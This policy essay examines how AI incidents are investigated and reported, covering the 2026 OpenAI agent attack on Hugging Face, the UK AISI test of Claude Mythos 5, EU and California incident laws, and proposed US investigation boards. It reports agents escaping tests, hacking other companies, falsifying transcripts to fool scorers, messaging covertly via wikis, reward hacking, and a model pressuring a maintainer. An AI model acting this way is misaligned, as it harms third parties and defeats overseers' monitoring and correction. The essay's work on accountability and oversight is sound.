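The Department of Homeland Security had already asked Congress in 2023 to give the board a permanent legal basis. *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, drafted by the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would let the board demand evidence and also give companies a reason to hand it over before the board demands it.

The board would first ask the company for information, and would treat anything the company supplied, whether in reply or unprompted, as voluntary. Claimants could not obtain the company's submission through discovery or use it in court, and journalists could not get it under freedom-of-information laws. Regulators could not punish the company using information that came solely from its submission, and sharing a document with the board would not waive any existing privilege.

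If the reply was deficient, the board could issue a subpoena with the approval of two-thirds of the government members voting. Industry members could recommend a subpoena but not vote on it. Subpoenaed material would get none of the guaranteed protections, but the board could withhold it from the public where other laws allowed. The board's own reports would be inadmissible in damages suits, as the NTSB's are.

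The company's ordinary records would remain open to discovery. In the hospital example, claimants would still have a 50% chance of finding the engineer's March memo in the developer's own files. The developer would therefore still expect to pay about $18 million whether or not it gave the board a copy, and volunteering the memo would no longer cost it an extra $6 million.

Suppose there is a one in three chance that the board will subpoena the memo, and that a subpoenaed memo always reaches the claimants. If the developer withholds the memo, the claimants' chance of getting it rises from one in two to two in three, and the developer's expected bill rises to $20 million. Volunteering it would save $2 million. The saving depends on the board knowing enough to ask for the right documents, and it would shrink if the board's published report alerted claimants to the memo.

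Lawyer-client privilege discourages companies from sharing what they find. If a law firm's consultants write a damaging analysis, giving it to investigators puts the protection at risk, so the company keeps it safest by showing it to as few people as possible. Under the 2023 proposal, a company could protect a new analysis by preparing it for the board and handing it over.

However, the draft protects only the submission itself and documents that the company creates "for the sole purpose" of preparing it. An engineer's analysis that also helped the company repair its agent would not qualify, so claimants could demand the company's own copy. Lawyers would tell engineers to keep the explanation separate from the repair, as they did after Capital One. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting any analysis written after an incident, whatever else the company uses it for, if the company promptly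 gives investigators all of it. The protection would have to exclude original records, such as transcripts.

The draft is also written as if the company supplying information is the victim. It lets investigators use what they learn to prosecute anyone suspected of committing the cyber incident, as long as they do not disclose the submission itself. A hacked bank would seldom worry about that exception. But if an AI agent broke into somebody else's network, its developer could be both the main source of evidence and a suspect. An AI statute would need to specify when prosecutors could use a developer's account against the developer.

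Technology companies wanted broader protection. Miller asked Congress to keep everything the board acquired out of lawsuits and regulatory proceedings, "whether voluntarily provided or otherwise". That might reduce subpoena fights like the one with Transocean, but it would also remove the advantage of volunteering evidence. The developer would expect to pay about $18 million whether it volunteered the memo or waited for a subpoena, and if it waited, the board might never learn that the memo existed.

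## How outsiders investigated two AI incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. They broke into some of the company's live systems before it shut them out on 13 July.

OpenAI then invited three outsiders to study what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had none of the NTSB's powers, so they depended on what OpenAI chose to show them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was in almost the opposite position when it investigated a second incident that month, because it had run the test that went wrong.

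### Six days at OpenAI

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

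OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry would cover. It said it started the period on 26 June because that was when a model first gained administrator access to the internal software the agents were misusing. It ended the period on 13 July, the date of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. The inquiry therefore left out 19 July, when agents took control of some of OpenAI's own systems. In practice, almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

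The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators concluded that it had. Many of its tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, which led the agents to look for ways to cheat.

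The outside investigators could study what the agents did, but not how training had produced that behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs were also out of scope. A claimant or regulator would particularly want to know what OpenAI's staff had noticed before the attack and how they had responded, but the public had only OpenAI's account of this.

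### Redactions and the thirty quotations

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report, except for a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' main safeguard was a statement on the first page that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

When OpenAI wanted to remove something, it and the investigators tried to agree on how to describe what was missing. If they had failed to agree about an important passage, OpenAI could still have removed it, but the investigators would have used the statement to warn readers about the disagreement. The marked cuts include some details of how the main model was trained and the method the investigators used to estimate how long certain gaps in the transcripts lasted. Readers have to trust the investigators' judgement about which cuts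 were important.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only thirty in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. However, the agents wrote in a clipped shorthand, and the investigators were sometimes unsure what it meant. They left out one passage about faking a record because it was not among the thirty and a paraphrase would have sounded more precise than their understanding of it.

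OpenAI also commented on successive drafts, and the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. The NTSB does not let companies edit its staff's analysis.

### What the third visit revealed

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set. Its staff had found these by searching for signs of the break-in, so agents that left other signs could have been missing.

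To check how complete their transcripts were, the investigators took random messages from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the agent in the transcripts for only three of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

On 3 August the investigators had asked OpenAI for broader data but said they were willing to publish without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI at first preferred that option because assembling the data would take time. After the check, however, it invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This time the investigators sampled 100 messages at random, traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them,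 and linked another six to agents in the set.

The extra data changed the investigators' answer about concealment. On the third visit, they learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to show a false result or hide the command an agent had run. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All the cases were small tests, but an earlier search for deception had missed all of them. If the inquiry had ended after the first visit, the public would probably not have learned from it that the agents could do this.

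This is the case's best evidence for both cooperation and independence. OpenAI supplied data that made the incident look worse, which a company that wanted only a favourable report could have withheld. But it did so after outsiders had shown that its first selection was incomplete. Anyone negotiating a similar inquiry should ask for the right to test whether the data are complete and to request more if they are not.

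### A participant helps read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Three people could not have read them in six days, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the rest on an unreleased research model.

Wijk and colleagues describe several mistakes by analysis agents. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to see events from the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless-sounding label. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A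 second, asked to review the episode, suggested that because the other agents had approved the change, the first might have overstated the problem.

The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They checked what they could by hand, but the analysis ran to well over a thousand pages. They did not have time to read much of the output from some searches, including one for attempts to evade security checks.

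There would have been no report in August without AI help. The doubts about this model would be easier to dismiss if the investigators had repeated the work with another developer's model and looked into where the two models disagreed. OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor, but running a model with published weights on machines inside OpenAI's offices would have avoided that problem.

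### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day the outsiders published theirs. It had read their drafts, but they had not seen its report. The two reports cover different subjects, and OpenAI's contains the more damaging facts about the company.

According to OpenAI, agents began leaving messages for one another on its internal software in May. Late that month, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a test of hacking ability. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded the software, OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the system and resumed the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face followed within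 days.

Some of this was already public through Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covered an early August presentation in which OpenAI described the outage and its investigation. The full report added the decision in June to let the test continue, and acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until about a week after they had broken in.

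OpenAI also explained how training might have caused the behaviour, which it had not let the outsiders investigate. It searched millions of past runs and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, got into the place where it was stored, copied it and received a good score. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. No outsider has checked these findings.

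The METR inquiry found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but their doubts rarely stopped them. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered warning a human and found between three and six, none of which gave a warning.

The reports disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI writes that they were looking for the solutions to their tests. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. But the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. In a passage quoted by Platformer, Cotra writes that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to get information about the scorer, "not to get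 answer keys."

The disagreement matters because it affects what developers should do. Storing the answers more securely could reduce the danger if the agents' goal was to get them, but would do little if their goal was to learn how to hide their cheating. The outsiders' explanation is more convincing because it accounts for what the agents did after they had the answers, and because the outsiders traced it through the agents' messages and reasoning.

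The reports also seem to conflict about falsified records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs used by its graders and monitors, while the outsiders found at least 96 transcripts that agents had altered. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record, but the outsiders thought a real scorer would probably have read transcripts like theirs. They could not ask OpenAI about its statement because they had not seen it. A safety board would normally settle such a conflict before publishing, but here the two sides published simultaneously and left readers to discover it.

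### What OpenAI's frankness cost

OpenAI says its response also involved outside counsel, assisted by experts including the security firm CrowdStrike. Hacked companies use the same arrangement to keep findings privileged. Some findings may have stayed in the lawyers' files, but OpenAI still published a 37-page account with a long list of repairs.

Senator Josh Hawley soon opened an investigation into OpenAI and called its decision to continue testing reckless. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* notes that the evidence for Hawley's charge came from OpenAI's own report. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would have been safer leaving the events of May and June out of its report.

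OpenAI would have gained very little by staying silent about the attack itself. Hugging Face had records of the break-in that included the name of an OpenAI server, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. In the earlier formula, the chance that the evidence would come out anyway was close to one, so OpenAI lost almost nothing by disclosing it. But only OpenAI had records of the decision on 27 June, and it published that decision anyway. This was candid, though OpenAI may also have expected investigators or litigants to find out eventually.

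### What other outsiders found in September

Outsiders soon found more without OpenAI's permission. On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that OpenAI agents had been passing messages through public wikis. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents had exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks while working on a test of web research.

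OpenAI said this activity was separate from the Hugging Face attack and disputed that it was hacking. It later acknowledged that agents had written to several websites. The Rundown AI's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions* reports that OpenAI had treated the episode as research misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions during research) rather than an ordinary security incident. OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such events. The label matters because security teams customarily notify the people affected by an incident, but no such custom exists for misaligned research models.

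Fortune (2026) then reported that researchers had traced agents to 12 more websites. The agents had edited one of them, a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, nearly 30 times. A public page of website statistics at Vanderbilt University had recorded the agents' requests, including someone's access key.

The finding most relevant to the August reports came on 16 September. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May. 李's *OpenAI AI智能体5月就疑似“探测”Hugging Face*, a Chinese account of the story, reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that on 13 May agents had broken into two users' accounts and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. This looked like reconnaissance, though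 there was no evidence that it had led to a break-in. Two outside experts thought the attribution to OpenAI's agents was sound.

OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of 13 May and had told Hugging Face about them privately. Its report does describe an agent using an exposed Hugging Face credential that day, but only to look for a file it needed. The report doesn't mention the malformed files or a second account. Wiedermann-Moeller's evidence therefore makes the event look like a warning rather than a nuisance, because it points to an agent testing another company's defences instead of just searching for a missing file. He thought OpenAI might have prevented the July attack if it had noticed the testing.

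李 also reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's staff did not realise their agents might be involved in malicious activity on RubyGems, a library of software packages, until outsiders published the evidence. Promises to protect companies that report would not help with incidents the companies have not discovered, but better monitoring would, and so would a way for outsiders to send in evidence.

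Wiedermann-Moeller and the wiki researchers could work without OpenAI's consent because the agents had left traces on other people's computers. Neither had access to the transcripts, so the wiki researchers could say only that the group of agents they had found was probably distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The METR investigators could read the agents' reasoning, but mainly for a single week in July. If they had been free to extend the period they examined when new evidence appeared, they might have matched the malformed files from May with the reasoning behind them.

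### Fear of not being invited back

In a footnote, the METR investigators say they were conscious that their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for answering questions readily and sharing more data when asked.

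METR had said something similar about its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed several developers with their cooperation. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stood by that report's conclusions too, and asked for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and the public.

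Few investigators admit to this kind of pressure, and the admission makes METR more believable. It also reveals a gap in the redaction statement, which covers whether OpenAI removed anything important but not what the investigators left out or softened before OpenAI saw the report. There is no reason to think they hid a major finding. Still, what a report written under these conditions asserts is probably more reliable than any conclusion drawn from what it omits.

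Critics thought the arrangement was inadequate. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent." They argued that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. Other critics said that an inquiry should not be called independent if its subject could redact the report.

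The critics are right that the terms were too narrow to answer the most important questions. The comparison with the NTSB also supports them. The NTSB can criticise Boeing harshly because it will investigate the next Boeing crash whether or not Boeing likes the last report. It can also remove a party from an investigation for breaking its rules. METR had no equivalent power over OpenAI, which could have ended the visits.

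But in August 2026, METR's realistic alternative was no inquiry. The public would then have had OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motive and its statement about falsified records, but no outside findings to check them against. The outsiders also published about six weeks after the attack, while a safety board can take more than a year. An early, limited inquiry is worth having as long as people don't treat it as the final one.

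### Access and its limits

Shortly before the first visit, METR proposed that outsiders lead the investigation of the worst incidents, or at least review it in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR accepted that a full inquiry might take weeks or months, and that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. The August inquiry was one of the narrower ones.

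| What METR wanted | What its investigators got |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to recreate events | About 1,300 transcripts covering most of the relevant activity, some with gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |
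| Retraining experiments | None |

The research model was the most serious omission. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that a harmful action alone does not show that a model is misaligned, because the action may have a benign explanation. When researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have usually found one. Investigators can test such explanations by changing the instructions or the surroundings and running the model again. METR could not do this with the research model and could only read what had already happened.

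OpenAI had a strong security reason for refusing. The model had just helped break into two companies' systems, including OpenAI's own. OpenAI had switched it off and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. But keeping the model locked away permanently would prevent anyone from learning why it behaved as it did. As a compromise, OpenAI could let investigators run it on isolated machines that OpenAI's staff control, with no internet connection.

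Transcripts can reveal how a developer trains its models, and these also contained stolen credentials and working methods of attack. OpenAI therefore let the investigators read them at its offices but restricted what they could publish. The restrictions protected OpenAI's secrets, but they also prevented the public from checking the thirty quotations against their context.

Interviews are easier to arrange, but an engineer explaining a training method can reveal as much as a document. One researcher told METR that the agents might have cooperated because training had taught them to work with other agents. The investigators could not follow this up because training was outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI's report later gave much the same explanation.

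METR could have checked that explanation by searching the training data. Developers guard this data closely because a competitor could learn a lot from it, and it is far too large to hand over. But the investigators wouldn't necessarily need a copy, because they could write the search, have OpenAI's staff run it, and inspect a random sample of the results. They did something similar when they worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine about 18.8 million entries from the message board's software and confirm that they contained no hidden messages.

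Retraining experiments are the hardest to arrange. Researchers would remove part of the training data, train the model again and see whether the behaviour disappeared. This would expose much of the developer's method, use a lot of computing power and take far longer than six days. It would also create new versions of a model that had attacked another company. Investigators could start with a small model, but a negative result would be hard to interpret, because a small model might never have been capable of the attack.

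### When the investigator ran the test

The UK AI Security Institute knew the circumstances of its incident firsthand because it was running the test in which the incident occurred. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

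In October the institute published its inquiry, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Unlike METR, the institute could replay the scenario with changes. When it told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, the model attacked just as often. Yet the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful when asked about it separately. These results make it harder to argue that the model simply misunderstood whom it was attacking, though it may not have believed what it was told.

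The institute also tried newer Claude models, which attacked less but more often said that they were being tested. They may have behaved better partly because they recognised the test, in which case they might not behave as well in ordinary use. The institute could not have discovered this possibility by reading only the original transcripts.

The institute also had a conflict of interest. It had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and the model could not have reached a real project without internet access. An inquiry focused on the model's character would draw attention away from those choices. Anthropic, by contrast, had an incentive to blame the institute's set-up.

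Anthropic instead called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its parallel report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, also published in October. A company's criticism of its own product is more persuasive than the same criticism from somebody who might share the blame. The institute could show which changes affected the model's behaviour, but only Anthropic had the training data, so the institute would have needed the company's help to find out where the behaviour came from.

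Neither the institute nor the developer was well placed to judge whether the institute should have run the test that way. The FAA would have had the same difficulty investigating the ValuJet crash. When a government institute tests dangerous models, someone outside both the institute and the developer needs to be able to investigate the institute's mistakes.

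## AI incident laws and proposed investigation boards

OpenAI let METR study the Hugging Face attack, but it could have refused. California had a law on reporting serious AI incidents, but officials there said it did not cover the attack. OpenAI notified European regulators under a law whose wording may not have required it to. Federal agencies have since asked developers to investigate and report incidents voluntarily, and members of Congress have proposed investigation boards.

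### Why OpenAI notified Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

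None of these clearly describes the attack on Hugging Face. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis from a legal think tank, treats harm to property as the only plausible category, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The drafters wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose. After ChatGPT's release they added rules for general-purpose models, but they never adapted the definition.

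The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The EU's code of practice does the same. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed it. One example in the guidelines is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI takes this as a sign that the rule covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

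OpenAI could also have argued that the Act did not apply, because it mainly covers models that a company has placed on the EU market. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement probably triggered the duty to report, and that OpenAI's report then had to cover the research model too. If every agent had run on the research model, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident.

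The notice is therefore weak evidence that the European rule works. Neither the guidelines nor the code is binding, and Hugging Face already knew about the break-in. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents had uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a software library, and some of them tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office. OpenAI's staff may not have known their agents were involved until outsiders published the evidence, but the company could have reported it then.

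Developers that sign the code accept more detailed duties than the Act sets out. After a serious cybersecurity breach, they must send a first report within five days, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also analyse the root cause and keep their documentation for at least five years.

The developer does this analysis itself. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that the European rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

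### California's threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, and less time if somebody is at imminent risk of death or injury. Developers send the report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

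On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, which LawAI sets out in a separate list of proposed amendments:

- Somebody steals or tampers with a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or bodily injury.
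- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, which means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could have applied. Snow spoke more than two weeks before METR's investigators reported that agents had falsified at least 96 transcripts, which is the kind of behaviour this category describes. But OpenAI would still have had to decide whether small faked tests materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and a company lawyer could honestly have concluded that they did not.

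Even when an incident qualifies, the developer has to give only the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. Cal OES cannot demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. If an AI agent corrupted a hospital's records and caused a patient's death, the developer could describe the event in two sentences and leave out an engineer's earlier memo warning of the fault.

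New York and Illinois have similar laws. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, and Illinois requires an annual independent audit. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) finds that none of the three states specifies what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer could report an incident and delete the transcripts the next day, unless a lawsuit or another law required it to keep them.

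California may close some of these gaps. An executive order directs state officials to propose a wider definition that covers attacks like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI has also asked for tougher rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

LawAI's proposal would require developers to report certain observable events, such as a model evading its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not they caused harm. Developers would find it harder to dispute whether such an event happened than whether a risk had "materially increased". Transocean spent years arguing about whether a floating rig was a "stationary source", and an AI developer would have even more room to argue about a probability.

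LawAI also proposes letting Cal OES compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate particular questions, examine the system with outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. The list of proposals includes no promise about how the state may use what developers tell it, so it would give investigators much more power without making engineers less wary of them.

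### Who can use a report against its author

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors cannot request them. Cal OES and the state's Attorney General can share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies. The public gets an annual summary that combines the reports.

The Attorney General also enforces the law, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. So the official who can sue a developer may also read its reports. Claimants may get the reports too, because California's public-records law does not change the rules of discovery. A hospital suing a developer could ask for the developer's own copy, just as claimants can ask a power company for the safety reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refuses to publish.

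The European Commission's reporting template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This stops an opponent from treating the filing itself as a confession, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in it. If the report states that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and staff let the test continue, a claimant who obtains it can rely on those facts without needing an admission.

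The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but lets them share some of it with foreign regulators that accept similar restrictions, so information reported to the Commission could reach US regulators. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers therefore report to the body that can fine them, a design that Wei and Heim found tends to hinder learning.

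### The federal requests of October 2026

The federal government became more involved after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed visa applications on a live State Department site. The White House's new AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer reports that a few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for doing so. The next day, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) jointly published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing.

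A White House demand binds a private company only as far as a statute supports it, but a developer that sells to the government has other reasons to comply.

The three agencies ask for much more than SB 53 does. They ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, write an after-action report, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. In early July, OpenAI resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken administrator control of its internal software. Under these practices, it would have looked for the root cause before resuming.

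The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an agent crosses a boundary that nobody told it to cross, from a case where an outsider caused the behaviour, for example by planting hostile instructions on a web page. The two need different repairs, but a developer often can't tell which has happened until it has investigated, so it makes sense to preserve the evidence in both cases and classify the event later.

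The practices also recommend that developers write frank after-action reports, a kind of document that many lawyers tell hacked companies not to write. These reports list what failed and what should have been done, and claimants could demand the company's copy, so the most conscientious developer would create the most evidence against itself. Under the Attorney General's guidance, however, prosecutors should ask whether a company's records permit a reliable account of events, which gives developers a reason to keep good records. Together, the two documents may encourage developers to keep excellent logs but write very little analysis of them.

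SB 53, in the codified text on Counsel Stack, lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent. A developer could then choose to follow the federal document, and would violate California law if it failed to comply. A stricter version of the October practices could therefore become enforceable without an act of Congress.

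### Two late warnings

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, but Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI publicly confirmed the breach on 23 September.

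Services Australia therefore went about three months without a warning. During that time it could not look for other damage with OpenAI's help, and it may have lost logs through routine deletion. A warning sent to a general inbox may also take days to reach someone who can act on it.

The Philadelphia police went about as long, from July to early October, without learning that an Anthropic model had sent them a false homicide tip. A false tip can send detectives after the wrong person, and the longer they believe it, the more work they may have to redo.

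Reporting deadlines would have shortened these delays only somewhat. Anthropic told the police within a couple of weeks of finding the tip, possibly within California's 15-day deadline, but most of the delay came before it found the tip. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to email the Australian government, depending on when in August it learned of the breach. The European code's five-day deadline would have shortened that substantially, but the breach would still have gone unnoticed for at least a month.

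A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can discourage developers from looking for incidents, because the deadline never starts if they don't search their logs. This is another example of Arlen's perverse effect. LawAI proposes a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, to discourage wilful blindness. Lawmakers could also copy the FAA's condition for pilots, who have ten days to report a violation from when they knew or should have known about it.

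Victims may be the first to notice an incident if they can tell whose agent they are dealing with. GovAI recommends more reliable agent attribution, which could mean that agents identify their developer when they visit a website or send a message. A detective who received a tip from a labelled AI agent could have called Anthropic in July. Labels would help less against an agent that was trying to hide.

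SB 53 and the European rules also send reports to officials, but neither requires developers to warn an organisation that their model has harmed. The victim usually needs a warning sooner than the regulator does, and needs less detail. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, calls for "timely notification of actionable information" to the right people. A bill could require developers to tell the victim immediately which systems the agent touched and how to shut it out, and let them explain the cause later. Lawyers would find it easier to approve a warning that contained no analysis.

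Outsiders also need somewhere to report what they find, since they discovered the activity on the wikis and on RubyGems before OpenAI disclosed it. California's SB 53 requires Cal OES to accept reports from members of the public as well as developers, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes citizen reporting alongside mandatory and voluntary reporting by companies, with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

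### Senator Markey's board and its rivals

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed the Australian breach. He argued that the public cannot rely on "companies with little incentive to disclose their failures". Johnson describes a board of five members, with no more than three from one party. The president would appoint them to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. The board would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic specialists, and could subpoena witnesses.

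This is much stronger than the former Cyber Safety Review Board, which had part-time members, no subpoena power and no statute to protect it. But a five-year term secures a member's independence only if the president cannot end it early.

The board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It would also examine near misses (which the bill describes as unauthorised attacks that were "narrowly averted"), weaknesses in the AI supply chain, and gaps in federal oversight.

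These terms fit some of the incidents of 2026 better than others. A model filed forms on a State Department website, which is a federal system, but it used the site as any applicant would, so a developer could deny that this was an attack. The Services Australia portal belonged to a foreign government. The Philadelphia tip involved no break-in. Even the attack on Hugging Face would qualify only if a company that hosts AI models counts as critical infrastructure, which is arguable in the United States because the government lists information technology as a critical sector.

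An agent that corrupted a hospital's records might also fall outside the bill. Hospitals are part of a critical sector, but the hospital had given the agent access to the records, so the developer could say the agent had made a mistake and attacked nobody. If Congress wants the board to study why AI agents exceed their limits, it should define what triggers an investigation by what the agent did, as the October practices do with control incidents. The board could then pick the cases most worth studying without having to prove in court that each one was a hack.

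Under the no-fault clause, the board would operate separately from regulatory enforcement and "without assigning legal fault or liability". This resembles the NTSB's mandate and should help keep the inquiry focused on causes. But a no-fault clause does not by itself keep a report out of court. The NTSB relies on section 1154(b) for that, which Congress had to write separately. A promise not to assign fault also does not restrain a prosecutor who reads an engineer's interview, as the SabreTech case showed.

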